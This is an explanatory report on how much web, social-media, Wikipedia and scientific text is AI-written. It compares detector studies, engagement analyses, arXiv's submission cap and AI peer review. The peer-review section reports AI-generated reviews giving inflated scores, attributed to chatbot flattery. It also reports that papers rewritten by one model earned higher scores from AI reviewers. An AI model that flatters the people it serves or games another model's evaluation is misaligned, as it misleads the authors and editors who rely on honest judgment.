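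The latest .gov figure comes from about 5 flagged pages out of 669, so detector errors alone could account for it. University and government sites, where a reader would look for many primary sources such as official statistics, so far contain little detectable AI text. On .com sites, the share of flagged pages has risen in every half-year since late 2022, and the latest rise was the largest.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted words and punctuation on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the use of em dashes roughly doubled, as did the use of a list of words that models use especially often, such as "delve" and "pivotal". The words had doubled by early 2024 and have hardly increased since, whereas em dashes did not rise sharply until 2025. The flagged share of .com pages has more than doubled since 2024, so tracking the words alone would have missed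 the continued spread of AI writing.

Fortune (2026) cites Pew's result alongside a report from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare that AI traffic overtook human traffic in April. The traffic figure doesn't show how much of the web AI wrote, because a page that only bots visit may still have a human author.

### Medium, Quora and Reddit

Common Crawl misses much of social media because it can't open pages that require a login. Sun, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to fill this gap with *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024). They collected about 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments from January 2022 onwards. They trained their detector, OSM-Det, on text by 12 language models and on human writing that included older posts from the same three sites.

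By October 2024, the share of texts the detector flagged as AI had risen from 1.8% to 37.0% on Medium and from 2.1% to 39.0% on Quora. On Reddit, where the data stop in July 2024, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. Some of the "AI" examples the detector learned from were human posts that a model had polished, so the Medium and Quora figures probably include a good deal of AI-assisted text.

The 2.45% of Reddit comments flagged as AI-written is close to the error rate of the detector, OSM-Det, which wrongly flags 1.70% of human Reddit comments. If OSM-Det catches 98% of AI comments, the corrected share is (2.45 − 1.70)/(98 − 1.70), or 0.8%. If the error rate is instead the 1.31% flagged in January 2022, the corrected share is 1.2%, so the true share is somewhere around 1%. The same correction lowers Medium's share only from 37.0% to 36.6%.

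In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) tried harder to avoid false positives. They took 38 million comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024 and dropped those shorter than 250 tokens, about three-quarters of the total. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probability it assigns to slightly altered versions. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was.

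On this strict test, AI text was marginal on Reddit as a whole but noticeable in some communities in some months. The share peaked at 6.3% in r/askscience and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice, both in July 2023, and never went above 1.3% in r/politics. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who want to argue for their own views have less use for a chatbot than people answering questions, which seems plausible.

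Their explanation for the highest peak, 8.5% in r/teenagers, is less convincing. They say the community's share was high in every period they analyzed and conclude that teenagers adopted AI early. But the data begin in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, so the early high scores were probably false positives, perhaps because members repeat jokes and stock phrases that a language model can easily predict.

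The two studies also compared how readers responded to AI and human text. On Reddit, AI comments got about as many votes as human ones. On Medium, articles classified as human got more likes and comments on average. But Sun and colleagues found that Medium authors with at most a thousand followers had the highest average AI rate, 54%, and that the rate gradually fell to 25% or less among authors with larger followings. People with few followers get few likes whatever they write, so the Medium comparison can't show whether readers were avoiding AI.

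### LinkedIn and X

The most-quoted figures for 2026 come from browser extensions that label posts as a user scrolls. Both companies that publish these figures, Pangram and GPTZero, sell AI detectors and gain customers when people worry about AI text. Much of that worry is about "AI slop", which AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026) defines as low-quality, mass-produced AI content.

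*AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports on 1,002,627 posts scanned since late April for users who had agreed to share their data. According to The Decoder, the AI detector Pangram labelled 30% of LinkedIn posts between 50 and 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 41% of longer ones. On X, the figures were 9% and 29%. Pangram also labelled 23.9% of X's long articles, a separate format from posts, as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted.

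*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) covers 43 million distinct posts that users of the AI detector GPTZero scanned between February and October 2026. From July to October, the detector labelled 18% of posts on five social networks as AI and another 3% as mixed. LinkedIn had the highest AI share at 42%, followed by Facebook at 25% and X at 13%, while Reddit and YouTube were each at about 5%.

Neither sample is random. People choose to install an AI detector, and nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the measured share of AI text. They may work in fields such as marketing, where colleagues post a lot of AI text, or they may avoid it. In Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), a software engineer says he no longer opens the posts the extension flags. A feed that learns from his clicks might then show him fewer of them. According to Antipov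 (2026), in *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты*, GPTZero acknowledges that its sample depends on who uses the extension and what their feeds show them, so the results don't automatically apply to everything on a platform.

404 Media, where Pangram has advertised, argues that such data may be more useful than a count of everything published, because they cover posts that somebody saw. That is an advantage when studying what people learn from. But the figures aren't shares of views. Pangram counts each post once and GPTZero counts distinct posts, so a post that ten thousand users scrolled past counts the same as one that a single user saw.

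These estimates also depend heavily on post length. In GPTZero's data, the AI share was 5% for posts of up to 300 characters and 38% for posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters. Pangram skips anything under about 50 words, which is roughly what fits in a standard 280-character post on X, so its figure for X leaves out most ordinary posts. LinkedIn's longer posts explain only part of its lead, because it was also ahead when Pangram compared just posts of over 250 words.

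The mix of posts and replies matters more on Reddit. Pangram found that 11.6% of posts that start a discussion were AI, while 98.1% of replies were human. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items it scanned. The two older Reddit studies reported mainly on comments, so their low figures describe the part of the site where people use AI least.

*More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the share of AI posts in GPTZero's data rose from 10% early in 2026 to 19% in July, then settled at 18 to 19%. This rise is hard to interpret because the early figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the later one adds Facebook and YouTube. Bloomberg's figures for LinkedIn, about 30% in March and 42% in July, are easier to compare because they cover a single platform.

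GPTZero attributes the levelling off to measures that platforms took against AI content. If so, people may be writing as much AI text as before. Platforms can keep AI posts out of feeds by ranking them lower, without stopping anyone from posting them. An extension that reads feeds can't distinguish between people posting less AI text and platforms ranking it lower.

Originality.ai, a third seller of detectors, classified 81.2% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as likely AI, about twice Pangram's figure for long posts. Each post had at least 100 words. False positives are unlikely to explain the gap, because correcting for an error rate of about 4%, as in Epoch AI's test, would still leave about 80%. More likely causes are the choice of posts, which came from nine topics instead of anyone's feed, and a broader definition of AI writing. If a chatbot rewrote a person's draft, one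 company might label the result "mixed" and another might label it "likely AI".

### Do LinkedIn readers reward AI posts?

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity*, avoided the problem with the Medium comparison by comparing posts by the same author. They used EditLens to score 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, posted by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026. They defined engagement as the number of reactions, such as likes, plus the number of comments.

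Only authors with two or more posts can be compared with themselves, which left 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. The model splits the AI score of each post into the author's average and the post's deviation from that average. Leaving out the terms for the author, follower count and date, it is

log(1 + engagement) = β × deviation + …

An author's fame affects all of that author's posts alike, so it can't produce a positive β. The estimate was β = 0.152, which means that a post scoring 0.1 above its author's average had about 1.5% more engagement (0.0152 on the log scale). For the median post, which had 76 reactions and comments, that is roughly one more reaction or comment. A difference of 0.1 is large on this scale, nearly the gap between the average score of LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT (0.39) and that of recent ones (0.50).

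Length explains most of the extra engagement. A post with an AI score 0.1 higher was 3.0% longer, and the coefficient for the log of word count was 0.31. Multiplying log(1.03) by 0.31 gives about 0.009, or 60% of the 0.0152 increase in log engagement. Links explain most of the rest. A post with a score 0.1 higher was 11.9% less likely to contain one. Since 23% of posts had a link, that means 2.7 fewer posts with links per hundred. Links were associated with a drop of 0.19 in log engagement, and 0.027 × 0.19 is about 0.005, or 34% of the increase.

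AI-assisted posts also more often asked readers to comment, share or follow, but these requests explained only about 5%. Once the model held ten such features constant, the association between AI and engagement was close to zero, except for a small remaining association with comments. Readers don't seem to have liked AI prose for its own sake.

The design can't show that AI caused any of this. Suppose a manager announces a new product in a long post polished by a chatbot, then the next day writes two lines about a news story and adds a link. The first post will have the higher AI score and the higher engagement, but it might have done just as well without the chatbot. In that case, its length is a sign of how much the manager cared about the post. If instead the chatbot made the post longer and the length attracted readers, then AI did contribute, but the calculation would give the same result.

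The detector could also create some of the association by giving higher scores to long, tidy posts regardless of who wrote them. It classified 6.56% of the pre-ChatGPT LinkedIn posts as "AI-generated", its top class, which is a high false positive rate. Running the same comparison on those old posts would test this. If higher-scoring posts got more engagement even then, the score must be picking up something other than AI.

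Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second halves of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement per post, and those whose score fell by as much lost 6.4%. The first group also posted 10.7% more often and wrote 22.8% more words in total. Fixed differences between authors can't explain these results, but changes in their lives could. For example, someone who starts looking for a job may start using AI and posting more eagerly in the same month. Only an experiment that gave AI help to authors at random would separate the effect of AI from the effect of such changes.

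An author deciding whether to use AI has little reason to wait for that experiment, since AI-assisted posts take less effort and appear to do at least as well. Readers dislike AI writing, but authors don't see most of that dislike. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which people worry about AI slop, and experiments in which people thought less of a message when they believed AI had helped write it. On TikTok, labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement. But other studies found that readers are bad at recognizing AI text. The penalty seems to depend on readers knowing that AI was involved, and with an unlabelled LinkedIn post they usually don't.

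At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn announced a "Seems like AI slop" button that lets users register their dislike. Its product chief, Hari Srinivasan, called slop "a top priority for all of us" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that more than a million people clicked the button within a month. That is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, though many of them rarely visit. Individual authors can keep benefiting from AI even if their combined use of it makes the site worse to read.

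Among authors with at least two posts, the fifth with the highest AI scores included a link in 12.3% of their posts, compared with 33.2% for the fifth with the lowest. A link is often the only way to get from a post to the study or announcement it describes. Some of this difference may come from what people choose to write about, but readers of feeds with more AI text currently have fewer ways to reach a source.

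### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a small part of the web, but many people learn from it and language models are trained on it. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran detectors on articles created in August 2024. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles and a smaller share of the new German, French and Italian ones. Subtracting the expected false positives leaves at least 4% of the English articles, well below the shares on Medium and Quora in the same year.

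This figure covers only new articles, and most of what people read on Wikipedia is older. It also leaves out AI text that editors add to existing articles.

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite article text, but it still allows them for basic copyediting. Applying the rule therefore requires telling generated text from assisted text, which is what detectors do worst. Enforcement will depend largely on editors noticing invented references or claims that the cited source doesn't support. The 2024 estimate predates the rule, so it can't show whether the rule works.

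### Which figures can be compared

| Platform | Date | Method | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | July 2026 | Open EditLens, cut-off 0.2 | English page in a web archive | 10%; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT |
| Wikipedia | August 2024 | Detectors set to a 1% false positive rate | New English article | Over 5% |
| Medium | October 2024 | OSM-Det | Article | 37% |
| Medium | April–June 2026 | Pangram extension | Post over 250 words | 31% |
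| Quora | October 2024 | OSM-Det | Answer | 39% |
| Reddit | July 2024 | OSM-Det | Comment | 2.5%; about 1% corrected |
| Reddit | 2022–2024 | Fast-DetectGPT, cut-off 0.99 | Comment of at least 250 tokens | Marginal; monthly peaks up to 8.5% in one community |
| Reddit | April–June 2026 | Pangram extension | Item over 250 words | 13% |
| Reddit | July–October 2026 | GPTZero extension | Post in a user's feed | About 5% |
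| LinkedIn | June 2025–February 2026 | Open EditLens, top class | Post of at least 50 words | 23%; about 20% corrected |
| LinkedIn | April–June 2026 | Pangram extension | Post over 250 words | 41% |
| LinkedIn | July–October 2026 | GPTZero extension | Post in a user's feed | 42% |
| LinkedIn | July 2026 | Originality.ai | Public post of at least 100 words | 81% |
| X | April–June 2026 | Pangram extension | Post over 250 words | 29% |
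| X | July–October 2026 | GPTZero extension | Post in a user's feed | 13% |
| Facebook | July–October 2026 | GPTZero extension | Post in a user's feed | 25% |

The safest comparisons are between figures from the same detector and the same kind of sample. Readers can compare Pew's pages from year to year, and Medium in 2022 with Medium in 2024. Within one extension's data, they can compare LinkedIn with X or Reddit, ideally for posts of similar length, because both figures come from the same users and detector. Together, these comparisons support a rise in AI-written text since 2022 and a large gap between LinkedIn and Reddit.

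Comparisons across methods can mislead even when the numbers agree. Pangram's 41% for LinkedIn is close to GPTZero's 42%, but it covers only posts of over 250 words, and Pangram's figure for shorter posts was 30%. Medium's figure fell from 37% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, but the detector and the sample both changed, so the fall isn't evidence that its writers stopped using AI. The corrected 20% for LinkedIn, which assumes that EditLens detects 90% of AI posts, is based on public posts from an earlier period than the extension counts, which came from users' feeds.

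Only Originality.ai's figure for LinkedIn is above half. That figure is for long posts, and LinkedIn has the most AI text of any network in every count.

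## How much scientific writing is done with AI, and what has it changed?

By early 2026, researchers had used language models to help word most new papers in at least two sciences, biomedicine and astronomy. Much of that help was editing, and AI seems to have written only a small minority of papers from start to finish. AI's effects on science are harder to establish than how much it is used, partly because researchers who use it differ from those who don't.

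### Biomedical papers

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of papers in December 2025 were worded with some help from AI. They analysed 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, by extending the excess vocabulary method that Kobak's group had previously used on abstracts.

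Take the word "these". Its trend from 2018 to 2022 implied that 33% of abstracts would contain it in December 2025, and 50% did. The gap of 17 percentage points is a lower bound on the AI share, but a loose one. A third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so AI help could only show up in the other two-thirds. If p is the observed share and q the expected one, a tighter bound is

(p − q)/(1 − q) = (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25.

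This would equal the AI share if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word. No single word is that common, but nearly every AI-assisted abstract can contain at least one word from a large set. Holzwarth and colleagues started with 379 marker words, counted the texts containing at least one word from sets of different sizes, and chose the set that gave the highest bound. Nearly all texts contained a word from that set, so they treat the bound as an estimate of the AI share. In simulated data with a known AI share, the method came within two percentage points of it.

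These are the results for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random passage of 255 words |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without the abstract | 89% | 40% |

A long section gives authors more chances to use AI, so the passages of equal length are better for comparing sections. By that measure, AI help was about twice as common in discussions as in methods. The last row matters most for the claim that AI has taken over the production of text. AI had affected the wording somewhere in 89% of papers, but in only 40% of passages drawn at random from them. (The 40% may be somewhat low, because a short passage has less room for marker words.)

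All of these figures depend on the expected share, which nobody can observe after 2022. To test whether the change in scientific prose began with ChatGPT, *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) also placed the break in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021. The break in November 2022 was the largest in 19 of 20 comparisons. But the earlier dates often gave changes in the same direction, and in the examples the paper prints, these changes mostly grew from one year to the next. Scientific prose was therefore already drifting before ChatGPT, perhaps at an increasing rate. If the rate was increasing, a straight line through 2018–2022 makes the expected share too low and the estimated AI share too high.

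### Astronomy papers

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) searched the full text of 207,111 papers posted between January 2015 and June 2026 and found 392 whose authors stated that they had used a language model. Those 392 papers show how often marker words appear in AI-assisted astronomy prose, and papers from before 2020 show how often they appear in unassisted prose.

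The basic calculation is short. In 2025, 38 marker words were 2.6 times as frequent as before 2020. If assisted papers use them about 3.6 times as often as unassisted ones, then the assisted share s must satisfy

2.6 = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 3.6,

which gives s ≈ 61%. Saad and Ting's full model also allows for differences between subfields, for the slow rise of these words before 2020, and for changes in how strongly AI prose stands out. It gives 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

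The 95% range for the 2026 figure is 77% to 95%, but this covers only statistical error. Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed after 2020. They used the most cautious one for their main result, and the least cautious would raise the 2025 figure by 26 percentage points. The 2025 estimate never fell below 36% across everything they varied.

The most important assumption behind the estimate is that authors who declare their AI use and authors who don't use marker words equally often. If marker words were twice as common in papers with declared AI use as in those with undeclared use, the 2025 estimate would rise by 22 points, because more undeclared papers would be needed to account for the same total. If they were half as common, the estimate would fall by 4 points. Authors who want to hide their AI use have a reason to delete marker words, so the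 assumption is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

Authors have been deleting some of the marker words, or newer models have been using fewer. In 2023, AI-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as unassisted ones, but by 2026 only 1.5 times as often. A method that assumes a constant difference would count this decline as a fall in AI use. The decline also makes the 2026 figure depend more on the declared papers than the 2025 figure does.

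Saad and Ting make a serious criticism of the biomedical estimate. They ran Holzwarth and colleagues' method on ten neutral words in the astronomy papers, including "galaxy" and "redshift", and it found "AI help" in 51% of them. They blame length. The median body of an astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The simulation that supports the biomedical method couldn't have exposed this problem, because its documents had no length. (Saad and Ting's own model makes a similar mistake without the declared papers, finding AI help in 57%.)

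The random passages avoid the problem because they are all 255 words long, whatever the year. If AI had affected 68% of passages from discussion sections, then it had affected at least 68% of papers. For biomedicine, that is a safer figure than 89%, and it is still a clear majority.

### What counts as AI-assisted

Saad and Ting wrote their paper themselves and then had Claude edit the prose. Contaldi (2026), a physicist, reports in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* that an AI agent collected the paper's data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in under four hours, working from Contaldi's questions and about 60 instructions. A count of papers with AI-assisted wording does not distinguish between these two papers.

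Most use probably resembles Saad and Ting's. Almost all the astronomers who declared AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. Declarations are a biased sample, though, because editing is easier to admit to than drafting. In 2025, 0.81% of astronomy papers included a declaration of AI use, which is about one declaration for every 66 papers classified as AI-assisted by the model. Gray cites a survey from the same year in which 28% of researchers said they had used AI to edit their papers and 8% to produce a first draft.

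Counts of mostly AI-written papers are far lower than 89%. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a leading machine-learning conference, so its authors should be among the heaviest users of AI. Pangram scanned the submissions to its 2026 edition, which were reviewed in late 2025, and found that 9% had more than half AI text. Downes, an education researcher who summarized the results, reports that 199 submissions, or 1%, were fully AI-generated. Both figures may be slightly low, because the organizers had already removed some fully AI-generated papers. The detector also misses a good deal of AI-written science when the model imitates a particular author. Even so, AI did not write most of the papers submitted to this conference.

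### Why earlier estimates were near 10%

Gray reviewed the evidence and concluded that around 10% of the papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of AI use. That estimate is closer to the newer figures than it looks.

Part of the difference is due to timing, because Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for full papers rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, before reaching 89% in the final month. Publication also lags writing by six to twelve months, according to Gray, so many papers published in 2024 were written in 2023, when fewer people used AI.

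Estimates also depend on how much of each paper is checked and which fields are included. Most of the studies Gray reviewed covered only abstracts, and Holzwarth and colleagues find AI help in 31% of abstracts for 2024, compared with 52% of full papers. Gray's own count of 12% was based on full papers, but from every field. By 2024, papers with at least two of Gray's marker words were 3.7 times as common as before in engineering and only 1.3 times as common in philosophy, history and law.

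The largest difference is between a lower bound and a full estimate. Gray's 12% is the 12.2-point gap between the observed share of papers with at least two of eight marker words and the expected share of 14.2%. Dividing by the papers that could show a change, as in the tighter bound above, raises this to 12.2/85.8, or 14%. That still assumes that every AI-assisted paper contains at least two of the eight words. If only half of them do, the share is 12.2/(50 − 14.2), or 34%. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted papers contain at least two of these words, but it is certainly below 100%.

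Methods that try to give a full estimate can also disagree. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, whose estimates were 18% and 35% because their samples of AI text were generated with different prompts. Surveys are a useful check. In one from mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, close to the newer estimates for that year.

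### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how AI-assisted writing has affected science. It combines data on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review), 28,000 peer reviews, and 246 million views and downloads of papers. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024, so the results cover the first generation of chatbots but not the agents that came later.

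Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract their detector flagged as AI-written. They compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

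Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can show a gain in output when there is none. Suppose an author averages one paper a month and a lottery flags 30% of all papers. The month before the author's first flag contains, by definition, no flagged papers, and months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers overall. If output varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), the average for that month is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 papers. Later months still average 1, so output appears to rise by 43% although the author hasn't changed.

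The problem also appeared in real data. Renault and colleagues' replication with an AI detector gave an average gain of 0.36 on a log scale. Flagging papers that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave a gain of 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. The detector still gave a gain of 0.11 in a period before ChatGPT existed.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply that the error is real but explains only part of the gain. When they compared the detector's flags with equally frequent random flags, the detector's flags still gave a gain about 13% higher. They also tried designs that the error can't affect. In one, they identified adopters from 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. Another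 design, which included future adopters in the comparison group, gave a rise of 7%. The same tests found no gain in data from before ChatGPT.

A gain of 7 to 25% is more believable than the original figures, but even that may not be due to AI. Researchers with a backlog of results have more reason to try a writing tool, and they would have posted more papers anyway. The total number of papers also suggests a modest effect. Contaldi reports that arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by 8% a year between 2022 and late 2025, about their historical rate.

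### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Readers have long used good writing as a rough guide to good research, assuming that careful writers are also careful researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still works. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and the number of syllables in its words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a sign of quality.

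More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. These scores are a useful check on the publication result, because preprints from 2023 and 2024 had little time to reach a journal before the data ended. Pangram also found that ICLR 2026 submissions with more AI text got worse reviews.

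An editor who still trusts complex prose will therefore sometimes favour the weaker paper. But the study measured the complexity of prose, not its clarity. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, an economic analysis of AI in scholarship, Fourie (2026) points out that if AI only makes fluent prose easier to produce, the link between prose and quality should weaken until it disappears. For the link to reverse, authors with weaker evidence must rely on AI most. AI can also make prose more informative, by correcting bad English that would have hidden good evidence.

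Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors, with more papers to read and less to learn from the writing, may rely instead on the author's reputation and university. That would hurt the outsiders whom AI was supposed to help.

### What users of AI search read

Many people fear that AI will send everyone to the same famous papers. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this using records of how people reached documents on arXiv. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, when Google had nothing similar in wide use, so the researchers compared the change in what Bing users opened with the change for Google users over the same period.

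After the chatbot arrived, Bing users opened books at a 26% higher rate relative to Google users. The documents they opened were also newer, by about 0.18 years at the median, and had fewer citations. In their own papers, authors who adopted AI were likewise 12% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was 0.38 years newer on average, with slightly less citation impact.

This is evidence against the fear, at least for early AI search, although the changes in age are small. Some of the shift could have come from new users who tried Bing because of its chatbot. The records also leave out anyone who read the chatbot's answer and didn't open a source. AI search may have led people to a wider range of sources while reducing the number of people who opened any.

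### Peer review

Researchers also use AI to judge papers. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reports that submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 7,404 for 2024 to 19,814 for 2026. According to *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Slashdot's repost of a Nature report, each reviewer had about five papers to review in two weeks, a load the conference's senior programme chair called much higher than in the past.

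Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. Pangram had labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. ICLR let reviewers use AI as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so an AI-generated review did not in itself break the rules.

The 21% is less certain than its wide circulation suggests. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran a second detector on the reviews of about 600 of the papers:

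| Detector | AI-generated | AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Pangram) | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The two detectors' estimates of how many reviews AI wrote differ by a factor of almost five, but both indicate that AI affected more than half of them. No one knows which estimate is right, because the reviews have no reliable labels.

ICML, another machine-learning conference, detected AI-written reviews without relying on writing style. According to Baumann and colleagues, its 2026 organizers put hidden watermarks in the PDFs they sent to reviewers so that they could identify reviews a chatbot had written from the file. They found that about 1% of all reviews broke a no-AI rule the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. The 1% figure is a minimum for AI use, because it leaves out reviewers who were allowed to use AI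 and those who evaded the watermark.

AI-generated reviews at ICLR gave slightly higher scores than fully human ones, averaging 4.4 compared with about 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributes this to chatbots' tendency to flatter people. Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may also be less critical to begin with, perhaps because they haven't read the paper closely.

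AI reviews were also somewhat more alike across different papers, and their scores were worse at predicting which papers the conference accepted. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, human scores rank the accepted paper higher 82% of the time and AI scores 71%. This probably exaggerates the difference, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. The people deciding may also have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

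Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers score 60 of the papers, then had a language model rewrite the papers without any new research and submitted them to the AI reviewers again. The scores rose by 0.45 points on average. An author can therefore use one model to get a higher score from another, possibly without breaking any rules, since conferences generally allow AI help with writing.

AI reviewing has some advantages. Another AI conference, AAAI, provided openly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, and participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and focused too much on minor issues. Human reviewing is not a high standard to beat, either. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which whether a paper was accepted depended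 a good deal on which reviewers it got.

### arXiv's growth and its new limit

Contaldi looked for the effects of AI using only the number of papers on arXiv and their metadata, without an AI-text detector. Submissions had grown by about 9% a year for decades. Growth sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, because of the boom in AI research. It sped up again between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work on long tasks by themselves.

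The second rise happened mainly outside computer science, where submissions have since run 17% above their trend. Mathematics changed most. Its submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of that growth came from more authors, and the rest from more papers per author and smaller teams. Single-author papers rose from 29% to 37% of the total.

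The pattern across fields suggests that AI agents were responsible for the growth. Growth was strongest where a person can do all the research at a desk and weaker where it needs experiments or observations. In particle physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22% a year, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 14% to 11%. In quantitative biology, total output fell by 3% but single-author papers rose by 44%, as would happen if agents did the work of junior colleagues.

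One finding fits poorly with this explanation: in the only survey available, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent. Contaldi answers that what matters is how well the tools handle a field's central task, not how many people have a particular product. That is reasonable, especially now that models can prove theorems, but submission counts can't confirm it or show whether the extra papers are any good.

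On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In the official announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could produce papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain those who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain. Monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Contaldi notes that arXiv also complained of thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

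404 Media had earlier reported that arXiv would more strictly enforce its rules on review articles and opinion pieces in computer science, because AI had made them so easy to write.

Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the new limit, to 42,152, another record and 4% more than in September (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the policy had no effect, since the total might have been higher without it. But Contaldi had predicted that the effect would be small. Only 23.5% of September's mathematics papers had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month, and the limit could not have stopped any of the others. Even those authors can often ask a co-author to submit. A limit per person won't stop the growth if it comes mostly from new people with one or two papers each.

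### Who gains from AI assistance

The best argument for AI assistance concerns researchers who write in a second language. Fourie imagines one who reads English fluently but takes three hours to write a page that a native speaker writes in one, and whose reviewers still complain about the language. A model removes most of that extra work without changing the evidence. The researcher can spend the time on research, and reviewers can judge the paper by its content. Gray worries about undisclosed AI text but sees translation as a great opportunity because it lets more people take part in science.

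Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, AI helped with 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most are. South Korea had the highest share, at 85%, and the United Kingdom the lowest, at 28%. The vocabulary of the two groups has converged. In 2022, 79% of papers from the first group and 92% from the second contained at least one word from a fixed list of markers. By 2025, the figures were 95% and 96%.

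Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 24% to 46%. It makes sense that second-language authors would gain more, but part of the difference could come from the dating error that Renault and colleagues identified. That error grows with the share of an author's papers that get flagged, and second-language authors use AI more, so their papers probably get flagged more often.

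Part of the case against AI assistance is that reviewers and readers have to spend time on every extra paper, whether or not it contains anything new. Gray cites a study in which papers with AI marker words were almost twice as likely to be retracted. People who fake results may find AI convenient, so this doesn't show that AI made the papers worse, but the higher retraction rate still adds to the work of checking. Some AI-assisted papers also cite references that don't exist.

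The other part of the case is about the author. Fourie describes a historian who has a familiar explanation for some events and a less familiar one that accounts for an awkward document. If she asks a model for a draft before writing down her own view, it will probably return the familiar explanation in clear prose. She can still change it, but she is editing a finished text instead of working out an argument from the archive. She may never develop the better explanation, and if she works this way for years, she may become worse at judging explanations. If many historians do the same, the field may consider fewer explanations.

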